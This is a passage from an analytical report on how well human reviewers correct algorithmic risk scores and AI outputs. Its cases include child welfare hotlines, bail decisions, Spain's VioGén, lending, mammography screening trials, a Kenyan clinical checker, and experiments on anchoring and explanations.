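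A tool's errors may also fall more heavily on one group than on another. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with a rule, never adopted by the county, to investigate every child with a high score. Under that rule, 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points.

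The comparison is slightly biased against the tool, because the rule would have had the county investigate 58 per cent of all children, while staff investigated fewer than half. But the same data show that the gap would still have been nearly 12 points if the county had investigated only the 26 per cent of children whose scores put them in the mandatory group.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to decide without people. They instead compared the years before and after its introduction. The racial gap in investigations fell by 3.3 points from about 11. Stapleton and colleagues' data show a much smaller change, from 7.8 to 7.1 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports rather than children and covered 2010 to 2019, which may explain some of the difference. Two of them, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan,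 helped develop the tool.

The gap narrowed mainly among high-scoring reports, where the default is an investigation. The default seems to have narrowed it by leading screeners to treat Black and white families with similar scores more alike. This is compatible with Stapleton and colleagues' finding that staff produced a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone.

Nobody has settled whether the staff were also more accurate than the tool. The same team first calculated that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children and the staff for 46.5 per cent. After the county sent them corrected data, the figures became 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion either way. They also doubt that the test is fair, because it judges the staff by the outcomes that the tool predicts, while the staff were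 deciding whether a particular call justified a visit.

### Morning meetings in Colorado

Every screener in Allegheny County got the tool at the same time, so researchers there had to compare different years. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022.

Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers went through the new reports. Someone read each allegation aloud. Then, for randomly chosen households, a member of the team (usually the supervisor) opened the children's risk scores, and the team talked until everyone agreed whether to send an investigator. Nobody had to follow the score or even look at it, but the teams wrote it down in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could.

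The model predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, mostly from the family's earlier contact with child protection. It did not use the new allegation. A child with no such history could therefore get a low score even if the caller clearly described sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. The county trained its staff with examples like this one before the trial began.

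The scores on the screen were also easy to misread. A score of 15 meant a 14 per cent chance of removal and a score of 20 meant a 48 per cent chance, so the last five points added much more risk than the first fifteen. The screen showed the percentage in a corner, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score.

Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children through the state's hospital records. Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a drop of about 0.03 per child from an average of 0.17. This result is only suggestive (*p* = 0.068). But these children also had fewer of all six kinds of hospital visit that the researchers had chosen in advance as signs of maltreatment. An index combining the six, which the researchers had not specified in advance, was 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046). They found no significant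 change in new reports or in removals from home, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

The teams investigated about 30 per cent of reports whether or not they had a risk score. Investigators found an injury on about 11 per cent of the children they visited when the team had a score, and on about 6 per cent when it did not. Children the teams did not investigate also came to slightly less harm afterwards if the team had seen a score, although that difference is less certain. Having the score changed which children the teams chose to investigate, but did not make them more likely to choose those it rated highest.

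When a score was available, the teams' meeting notes more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often distinguished a new problem from an old one. Each kind of remark became about 4 percentage points more common. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, which left more time to consider what the new call added. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The researchers can't rule out a simpler explanation, that seeing any score reminded the teams to think about the family's past.

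Access to the score also seems to have reduced racial disparities in investigations. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without access to the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. With access, the rates were similar. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Grimon and Mills have also corrected an earlier draft that reported a highly significant reduction in differences in harm between groups. That result came from a problem with a statistical command, and the corrected reduction is not statistically significant.

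These results show that the score helped the teams. A direct test of whether the teams improved on the score would have needed a third group of families, for whom the score alone determined whether to investigate, but the law did not allow that. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what might have happened if the county had investigated only the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They chose assumptions that favoured the score. For example, they assumed that a child outside that 30 per cent whom a team had investigated would have been just as safe without the visit.

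Even under these assumptions, which favour the score, the teams with access to it did slightly better than automation for any realistic benefit of an investigation, but the difference was not statistically significant. That is a respectable result for the teams, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation".

Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should have made investigations compulsory at the highest scores, as Allegheny County nearly does. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average if the team had not seen the score, and about 0.1 above if it had. Compulsory investigations might therefore have protected some children when teams had not seen the score, but would have added little when they had.

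In a second trial, in Northampton County, supervisors did act on the risk scores they received. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised whether supervisors received a score along with the usual case records, for 4,752 referrals over 14 months. When supervisors had the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more often went into foster care, while little changed for other children. There were also fewer subsequent reports of maltreatment.

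New reports are weaker evidence than hospital records because they depend on who is watching the family. Grimon and Mills found that police reports, which investigators often confirm, seemed to fall when officials had the score, while school reports did not, though neither change was significant. In the trial by Baron and colleagues, supervisors kept their discretion throughout, so this trial too measures the effect of giving officials a score, but not whether their judgment improves on the score alone.

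### Judges who override

Risk scores have made less difference in court. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges are free to ignore the scores, and the Pennsylvania judges Pruss interviewed mostly did.

A recommendation can change a judge's decision even if it gives her no new information. Judges in Kentucky already saw defendants' risk scores when they began to receive recommendations as well in June 2011. *Algorithmic Help* (2023), from the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, explains that they received a recommendation only if the score was below a fixed cut-off. Defendants just below and just above the cut-off pose almost the same risk, so a sudden difference in how judges treat them is probably due to the recommendation.

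Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. For example, if judges would have been lenient with 50 out of 100 such defendants without the recommendation, they would be lenient with 65 to 70 with it.

Judges were probably more lenient because the recommendation protected them from blame. A judge who releases a man on her own initiative may have to answer for it if he commits a crime, but if the instrument recommended release, she can point to the recommendation. Albright concludes that the results fit this explanation. The judge may not have changed her mind about the defendant. Whether the extra leniency was an improvement depends on how the released defendants behaved and how much harm detention would have done them.

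Kentucky's judges also applied the recommendations unevenly. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier paper in which Albright found that the gap in detention between Black and white defendants grew after the change. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode the recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. In Allegheny County, however, staff who departed from the tool narrowed its racial gap, so human discretion does not consistently reduce or increase disparities.

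*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, provides the most discouraging evidence about overrides. It examines bail decisions in one American city, using data that begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done. Most of them did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random, and random overrides of a mostly accurate algorithm add more errors than they remove.

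The other 10 per cent of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use than their peers of relevant facts the algorithm did not have, and were less inclined to overreact to highly salient events.

Suppose two judges each have a defendant with the same low risk score, and each overrides it and can give a reason. One judge learns at the hearing that the man has just lost his home and has nowhere to receive a court summons. She has a reason to doubt the score, because the algorithm did not have this information and it affects whether he will return to court. The other judge remembers a defendant with a low score who committed a notorious crime last year. That memory may trouble her more than a lost home would, but it is almost no evidence about the man in front of her.

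This helps to explain why most judges do worse when they override the risk score. A judge in the courtroom learns facts that no database contains, but she also forms impressions that have no bearing on what the defendant will do. To improve on the score, she has to tell the facts from the impressions, usually without learning how her earlier decisions turned out.

In the trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, did better than the recommendations alone. The instrument considered only age and criminal history, so she may have improved on it by using other information about defendants. But she may instead have done better just by being more lenient across the board, which requires no special knowledge of any defendant. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, suggests that the recommendations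 were unnecessarily severe unless a court regards missed hearings and new crimes as very harmful.

The same analysis found that the score had little overall effect on her decisions. It may have made her more lenient with women, whatever their risk, and stricter with men it rated as risky. It did not noticeably change racial differences in her decisions. These are preliminary results about one judge.

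A second trial of the instrument, in Utah, may help to separate what a judge knows from how severe she is. *Triage Score* (2026) compares judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone. The researchers had all the information the judges had at the time, including the affidavits in which police explain an arrest. They used generative AI to account for the affidavits' contents, which can influence both a judge's decision and a researcher's estimate of whether it was right.

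### Where VioGén's 95 per cent comes from

Spanish police officers using VioGén keep the risk level it assigns in 95 per cent of assessments, according to *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026), which takes the figure from the Eticas Foundation's audit. Most critics use this figure, and officials have given journalists much the same one. Critics and officials could still disagree about what it means, because careful officers who agreed with the system would produce the same figure as careless ones.

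Sanz Gallardo interprets human oversight as having become a formality. She argues that officers anchor on the system's risk level, that heavy workloads discourage them from reassessing it, and that accepting it is quickest because each level comes with a ready-made set of measures. A single closed category such as "low risk" also seems more precise than an officer's intuition. These explanations are plausible, and research elsewhere supports anchoring. But her article is a legal analysis, and the acceptance rate cannot show which explanations, if any, apply to VioGén.

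She also points out that of 247 women murdered after a police assessment, 55 had been rated at low or negligible risk. Lobna Hemid was killed in 2022 after a low rating. Sanz Gallardo argues this proves that the tool fails in critical situations as well as marginal ones.

The number is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing how many women had each rating. Most active cases are low-risk, so some killings will come from that group even if the ratings are as accurate as possible. The count also does not separate the system's mistakes from the officers'. To judge the officers' review, someone would have to check the 55 files for signs of danger that the form left out. Review failed if an officer wrote down such a sign and still kept the risk level. If the file contains no such sign, the officer may not have asked the right questions, or the woman may have been too frightened to answer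 them.

In the 2025 version, VioGén 2, the ministry abolished the lowest risk level, required officers to collect more qualitative information about the woman's circumstances during the interview, and introduced personal protection plans and closer coordination between institutions. Sanz Gallardo, who lists these as the main changes, sees the reform as an attempt to give officers back some real judgment.

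Abolishing the bottom level helps women even if officers approve every rating, because negligible is no longer a possible rating. The new interview requirement is more relevant to review, because officers can override a level sensibly only if they know something that the form's indicators do not cover, and a fuller interview may give them that. But they still cannot lower a level, so what they learn can only lead them to raise it. The 95 per cent figure describes VioGén before the reform, so it does not show whether officers now change more levels, or whether they change the right ones.

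### Interest rates at LendingClub

Lending is a good place to test human review because lenders eventually learn whether borrowers repay. *Second Opinions* uses data from LendingClub, an American online lender whose algorithm priced loans. The company randomly selected some borrowers for verification, and a person could review the algorithm's decisions on them. Random selection matters because reviewers elsewhere often see only cases that already looked suspicious, and those borrowers would default more often whatever the reviewers did.

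Borrowers who went through verification paid significantly higher interest rates than others with identical credit profiles. The reviewers' adjustments helped predict who would later default, even after accounting for the algorithm's own prediction, so reviewers must have raised rates more for the borrowers who turned out to be worse risks. The higher rates alone would not show good judgment, since a nervous reviewer could add a little to every rate.

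The reviewers might have caused some of the defaults they seemed to foresee, because a higher rate makes a loan harder to repay. *Second Opinions* considers this possibility and concludes that the reviewers did recognise hidden risk.

Even so, a better prediction of default benefits the lender more obviously than the borrower. Some reviewers may also have raised rates because they were unsure about the algorithm or worried about their own position if a loan went bad. In that case, a borrower who would have repaid at either rate pays more because a person reviewed her file.

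### What the officials knew

These cases differ in what the official knew that the system did not, and in whether she had the freedom to act on it.

| Decision | What the official had and the system lacked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline, faulty scores | The call and the correct family records | Staff departed from wrong scores more often than from right ones |
| Colorado team meetings | The new allegation | Teams with the score did at least as well as the score alone is likely to have done |
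| Bail in one American city, 10% of judges | Relevant private information, which they used | Overrides were better than the algorithm |
| Bail in the same city, 90% of judges | Often the same kind of access, but with more reaction to salient events | Overrides were worse than the algorithm |
| Bail in Dane County | Whatever the judge learned in court | The judge beat the recommendations, perhaps by being less severe |
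| VioGén | Anything the woman said that the form does not cover | Officers kept the level about 95% of the time, with unknown effect on accuracy |
| LendingClub | Apparently no additional facts | Adjustments helped to predict default |

Access to extra information partly explains where review helped. In every case, the staff in Pennsylvania and Colorado heard what the caller had alleged, which was clearly relevant to the decision. The students in Sele and Chugunova's experiment saw only the nine facts that the model had already used, and they made its estimates worse. But extra information is not enough on its own, because most of the judges had it and could not pick out the part that mattered.

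LendingClub's reviewers are an exception in the other direction. *Second Opinions* attributes their success to how they processed the same borrower information, not to any facts the algorithm lacked. This can happen if an algorithm uses some of its data poorly, for instance by missing an odd combination of details that an experienced lender would recognise. Reviewers may be less likely to have this advantage over a newer model that has learned from more loans.

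The Colorado county kept the current allegation out of its model partly because the text of new reports never reached the state's servers. Grimon and Mills think this may have helped, since it gave the teams something of their own to contribute and reminded them that their diligence mattered. Their trial did not include a model that used the allegation. Such a model might have predicted better but left the teams with less to add, and it is hard to guess which model would have been better for the children.

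## What happened when doctors reviewed AI findings in practice

A radiologist who reviews an AI finding has an advantage over most of these officials because she can look at the evidence herself, such as a spot the software marks on a mammogram. Screening programmes also learn about many of their mistakes because they record which women are later diagnosed with cancer. Breast screening therefore offers some of the best evidence on how doctors review AI findings for real patients.

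### The older software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is older software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram so that the radiologist looks again at any she overlooked. It was expected to reduce the number of missed cancers.

Fenton and colleagues studied American screening after clinics introduced CAD. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) write in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose by 34 per cent, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms. Chance could explain that rise (*p* = 0.09), and detection of invasive cancers did not increase. Some in situ cancers would never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them does not always help. CAD also increased false positives and costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that its use in screening could not be justified.

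This kind of help is difficult to provide because cancer is rare. If 5 in 1,000 women have cancer and the software puts one false mark on each woman's images, the radiologist has to dismiss 200 false marks for every cancer, and she may start dismissing true marks as well.

### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The MASAI trial used a newer system, Transpara, trained on more than 200,000 examinations. Nearly 106,000 women took part at four screening sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. A computer randomly assigned each woman's mammograms to AI-supported reading or to ordinary reading, in which two radiologists examine the images and the second can see the first one's assessment.

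In the AI group, Transpara first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also flagged roughly the riskiest 1 per cent. For scores of 8 and above, it marked suspicious areas and scored each one.

The radiologist saw the overall risk score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until she had read the images and switched them on. She could then clear the woman, recall her for further tests or refer the case to a meeting of two radiologists. Under the trial's instructions, she was to recall women with the extra flag unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

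Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the score early so that it would influence them. They hoped radiologists would require stronger evidence to recall a woman with a low score than one with a high score, which is the best strategy in signal detection theory.

The results come from two later papers, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026).

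| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported reading found 29 per cent more cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51) with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives.

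The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it raised this rate by no more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The result narrowly met that limit but does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

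Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The women were randomly assigned, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. Most of the extra ones would probably have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer earlier is valuable if it is dangerous, but leads to needless treatment if it would never have caused symptoms. Hernström and colleagues report somewhat reassuring results, because the extra cancers were mainly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and low-grade in situ cancers did not increase. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

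### Whether the radiologists could correct the AI

The radiologists did not follow every AI flag. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, Transpara put its extra flag on 490 in the AI group. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women but recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. In the full trial, they recalled a similar share of flagged women, 38.9 per cent.

If the radiologists had recalled the other 301 women too, they could have added up to 301 false positives to the 617 already in that group. Hernström and colleagues take the low recall rate as a sign of how important it was for radiologists to have the final decision, and they are right about false positives. But some of the 301 may have had a cancer that the AI had located and the radiologist dismissed, and only later diagnoses could show how many. This happened in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading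 breast screening cohort*, a reader study in which AI read first. The second readers missed cancers 45 times, and in 13 of those cases the AI had correctly marked the cancer.

Radiologists rarely made the opposite kind of correction, finding a cancer where the AI reported low risk. Among the first 80,000 women, 30,464 in the AI group had scores of 1 to 7, and screening found cancer in six of them, or about one per 5,000 examinations. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would read for about 100 hours to find one. Some of the six may have been recalled because they reported a lump, not because a radiologist saw something the AI had missed. Such symptoms accounted for about a quarter of the recalls among women whose mammograms had a single reader.

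Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because false positives did not rise. But if a low score made radiologists careless, they would miss cancers without raising the false positive rate. The later figures on interval cancers are more relevant, and they suggest that the arrangement as a whole was no worse than ordinary reading. However, the marks could have helped radiologists find enough extra cancers to offset those missed through carelessness or through having one fewer reader.

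The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's decisions. It also cannot separate the effects of the risk score, the marks and the change in the number of readers. The readers were mostly very experienced, worked at a single centre and knew which group each examination belonged to. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, the team plans to run the AI on the control group's examinations, which should help show how it changes what radiologists do.

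### When the machine checks the radiologist

Software can also review a decision that a doctor has already made. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at 12 German screening sites. Its "safety net" gives no alert while the radiologist reads an examination. If she judges it unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert shows her the area and prompts her to reconsider.

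Among 260,739 women screened with the system, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts. They accepted 1,077, or 48 per cent, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because a second reader also examined every woman's mammograms and might have caught some of the cancers. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women who had cancer.

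After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and slightly fewer women were recalled with AI. This evidence is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. Some used it to read examinations that the software had tagged "normal" and switched to their usual program for the rest. The researchers adjusted for this habit and found similar results with several other methods, but they could not rule out every other difference between the two groups. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the system.

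In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 German women without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist or the AI flagged an examination as suspicious, it went to a consensus meeting, where the AI's result was available.

The programme found 115 cancers. The AI alone had flagged 10 of them, and the radiologists had picked out 13 that the AI had not sent to the meeting. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type with a relatively good prognosis, while four of the 13 that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

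The extra reader also created more work. The number of cases discussed at consensus meetings rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and the programme recalled 838 women instead of 689, about 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer found. The study does not include later diagnoses, so these figures leave out any cancer that all three readers missed.

Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI is cheaper. AuntMinnie reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist with AI did about as well as two radiologists and produced fewer false positives.

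### A checker in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check a much broader range of decisions. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, practitioners who deliver much of Kenya's primary care. Penda had built reminders for some common conditions into its medical records, but fixed rules could not cover the variety of patients' problems.

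The newer tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes against national guidelines during the visit. It shows green, yellow or red depending on how serious a concern it finds. The clinician decides whether to change anything, and the patient never sees the tool. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed a child's suspected heart defect without AI Consult. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

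*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Those with the tool made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking a patient's history, 10 per cent fewer in ordering investigations, 16 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. These are net figures, so they already account for any correct decisions that clinicians changed to wrong ones because of the tool's advice.

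A randomised trial of AI Consult followed, with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. epocrates reports that reviewers who did not know which clinicians had used the tool found that its users wrote more complete notes, made more appropriate diagnoses and chose sounder treatment plans. But patients did not measurably benefit. ReachMD reports that treatment failed in 2.2 per cent of visits with AI Consult and 2.0 per cent without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe and the decisions as better.

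Better decisions may not change this outcome, because many patients in primary care recover even if their treatment is not ideal, and the harm from a missed chronic disease may take years to appear. The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. With about 4,800 patients in each group and a failure rate of 2 per cent, chance alone could produce a difference of half a percentage point, or a quarter of all failures. If the tool had prevented one failure in six, the trial would probably have missed it.

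Another possibility is that some of the improvement was in record-keeping rather than care. The reviewers judged care largely from what the clinician had written, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. A clinician who asked about a fever but did not record it would seem to have given worse care than one whom an alert reminded to write it down, even though both gave the same care. The trial used GPT-4o, and newer models may catch more errors, but whether patients benefit still depends on which alerts clinicians act on.

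### Three different tasks

Some experiments with radiologists gave much less encouraging results than the screening programmes. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave professional radiologists AI predictions about past chest X-rays. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists' assessments more accurate, although information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations.

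The second mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow, and the AI reports a high probability of disease because of the same shadow. She becomes much more confident, even though both opinions rest on one piece of evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to both. The AI they tested is now old, but people in the more recent fact-checking experiment also gave too little weight to the AI when it was confident.

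Screening programmes have begun to divide cases between AI and doctors. In the MASAI trial, most examinations had one reader instead of two. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations their software tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15 per cent lower.

Human review of the examinations tagged "normal" led radiologists to recall 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer. The other 1,885 recalls were false alarms. On these figures, reading the tagged examinations was worthwhile if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Many people would accept that ratio, since a recall often means no more than extra images, and only 82 of the 1,905 women had a biopsy. The ratio leaves out the radiologists' time, which would also have to count against the review. They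 might have found more cancers without the tag, because they spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one that the software had not classified.

The results differ partly because the doctors were doing different tasks. In an independent second reading, neither reader knows the other's answer, so neither can anchor on it. The programme benefits when the readers make different mistakes, as they did in Lehnen and colleagues' study, and nobody has to decide how much weight to give a probability. But every extra reader adds false alarms, which somebody has to sort out.

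When software flags a spot on an image, the doctor has the narrower task of deciding whether that spot is dangerous, and she can often find out by looking more closely. This works well in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 685 patients in which the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, rose from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent with the software. The gain was mainly in small growths, and the trial did not measure whether fewer people developed cancer. A false mark takes a moment of the doctor's attention if she can easily dismiss it, but the marks don't help her find growths the software has missed.

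A recommendation to approve covers the whole decision, and the reviewer can accept it without examining the case. It also doesn't show where to look, as an alert about a single spot does. The trials with planted errors mostly set a task closer to reviewing a recommendation, which may be one reason their results look so much worse than those of the screening programmes. They also measured performance on wrong suggestions separately, whereas MASAI measured the outcome over all women, and the AI was right for most of them.

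The instruction to recall women with the extra flag was the closest MASAI came to a recommendation to approve, and radiologists declined to follow it about three times in five. Police officers override VioGén far less often. But the radiologists had the image, years of practice at reading such images and colleagues to consult. They also recalled only about 2 per cent of all the women screened, so when they rejected a flag they were making their usual decision, whereas an officer who changes a risk level is doing something unusual.

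## How the order of work and the display change the review

In the MASAI trial, radiologists saw the software's risk score straight away but had to read the images before they could switch on its marks. Every organisation that installs an AI system makes similar choices about when reviewers see an output, what appears next to it and which cases reach a person. Researchers have tested several of these choices, and some that seemed sensible have worked less well than expected.

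### Judging before seeing the answer

The obvious remedy for anchoring is for the reviewer to write down her own answer before she sees the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique because it makes her think about the case.

Columbia University's biomedical informatics department describes an experiment in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it first. Its researcher Orson Xu and his colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, with a skin-diagnosis tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. But the order affected them too, particularly when they also saw an explanation first.

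The department's account gives the direction of this effect but not its size. More deference doesn't always lead to worse decisions, since some of the suggestions are right.

In a trial that measured accuracy directly, judging heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer did not help. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The paper describes all the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and a confidence rating, and could revise both after seeing the AI's answer.

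The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers so that it got worse with each block of ten recordings. It was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken.

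The participants' accuracy fell from 81.5 per cent in the first block to 58.3 per cent in the last. The two groups did about equally well over the whole trial. In the last block, however, those who saw the AI's answer first were right in 64.6 per cent of cases, and those who judged first were right in 52.1 per cent. Every AI answer in that block was wrong, so these figures are also the rates at which each group corrected the AI.

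Among participants who judged first, initial answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. These participants therefore did worse because they gave up correct answers after the AI contradicted them.

The evidence that judging first does harm is weak. The gap between the groups changed significantly from block to block (*p* = 0.037), but each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap in the last block, based on the published standard deviations, runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. A trial of this size could also have missed a modest benefit.

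### Why people give up right answers

A doctor who believes what she has heard about the AI's accuracy has good reason to defer to it when they disagree. Suppose she is right about 75 per cent of recordings on her own, she believes the AI is right about 96 per cent, and the two make their mistakes independently. In 1,000 recordings, she would expect the AI to be right and herself wrong in 240, and the reverse in only 30. Siding with the AI would then be correct in eight out of nine disagreements. But if the AI is really right only half the time, it would be right and she would be wrong in 125 recordings, and the reverse in 375. Keeping her own answer would then be correct in three out of four disagreements.

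Having her own answer first does not help her choose between these two policies, because she would have to notice that the AI had deteriorated, and few participants did. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

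This also helps reconcile the two experiments. Judging a case before seeing the AI's output keeps that output from influencing a reviewer's opinion while she forms it, and the skin study suggests that this matters. She still has to decide what to do if the AI disagrees, which was the difficulty in the heart-sound study. The skin tool also gave a fluent explanation, which could shape how a doctor looked at the case if she read it first. The heart-sound AI gave only the word "normal" or "abnormal", so reviewers had less to anchor on.

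Other results also suggest that order has a limited effect. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested different diagnostic workflows with 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Clinicians working with the AI still did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

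*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathology experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a sample before seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert then switched to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38, so they made the experts slightly less accurate, even though the experts had judged first.

The paper reports automation bias in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7 per cent. That rate probably understates the problem, because an expert could only make this mistake when she was right and the AI was wrong, and that cannot have been true of many of the 560 assessments.

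Even if judging first does not improve decisions, it records what the reviewer thought before the AI could influence her. An organisation that later checks the correct answers can count how often reviewers changed their minds for better and for worse, as the pathology researchers did. An organisation can also send disagreements between the reviewer and the AI to a second person, instead of asking the reviewer to decide which of them is wrong. Breast-screening programmes already do something similar when they send disputed images to a consensus meeting.

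### When an explanation helps

An explanation can make a bad output more persuasive, although many designers hope it will help reviewers recognise one. In the skin study, explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 per cent when the AI was wrong. Xu told Columbia DBMI that experienced physicians can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas other people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

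A 2024 Harvard Business School experiment also suggests that written reasons persuade people. Its 228 evaluators agreed with an AI's recommendations more often when those came with a written rationale. That helps only if the recommendations were better than the evaluators' own opinions.

The format of an explanation also affects the review. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow the model's wrong suggestions when it listed several possible diagnoses, a format that doctors use every day. One possible reason is that a list of diagnoses gives doctors no reasoning steps to check for errors.

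An explanation is most useful when it makes the answer easier to verify. Suppose a system flags a creditor's lawsuit to a court clerk as filed too late. If it adds that the account "appears old and poorly documented", the clerk knows roughly why the system flagged the case but still has to search the file. If it highlights the date of the last payment on page 31, she can compare that date with the filing date in a few seconds, and she can also see whether the system misread it.

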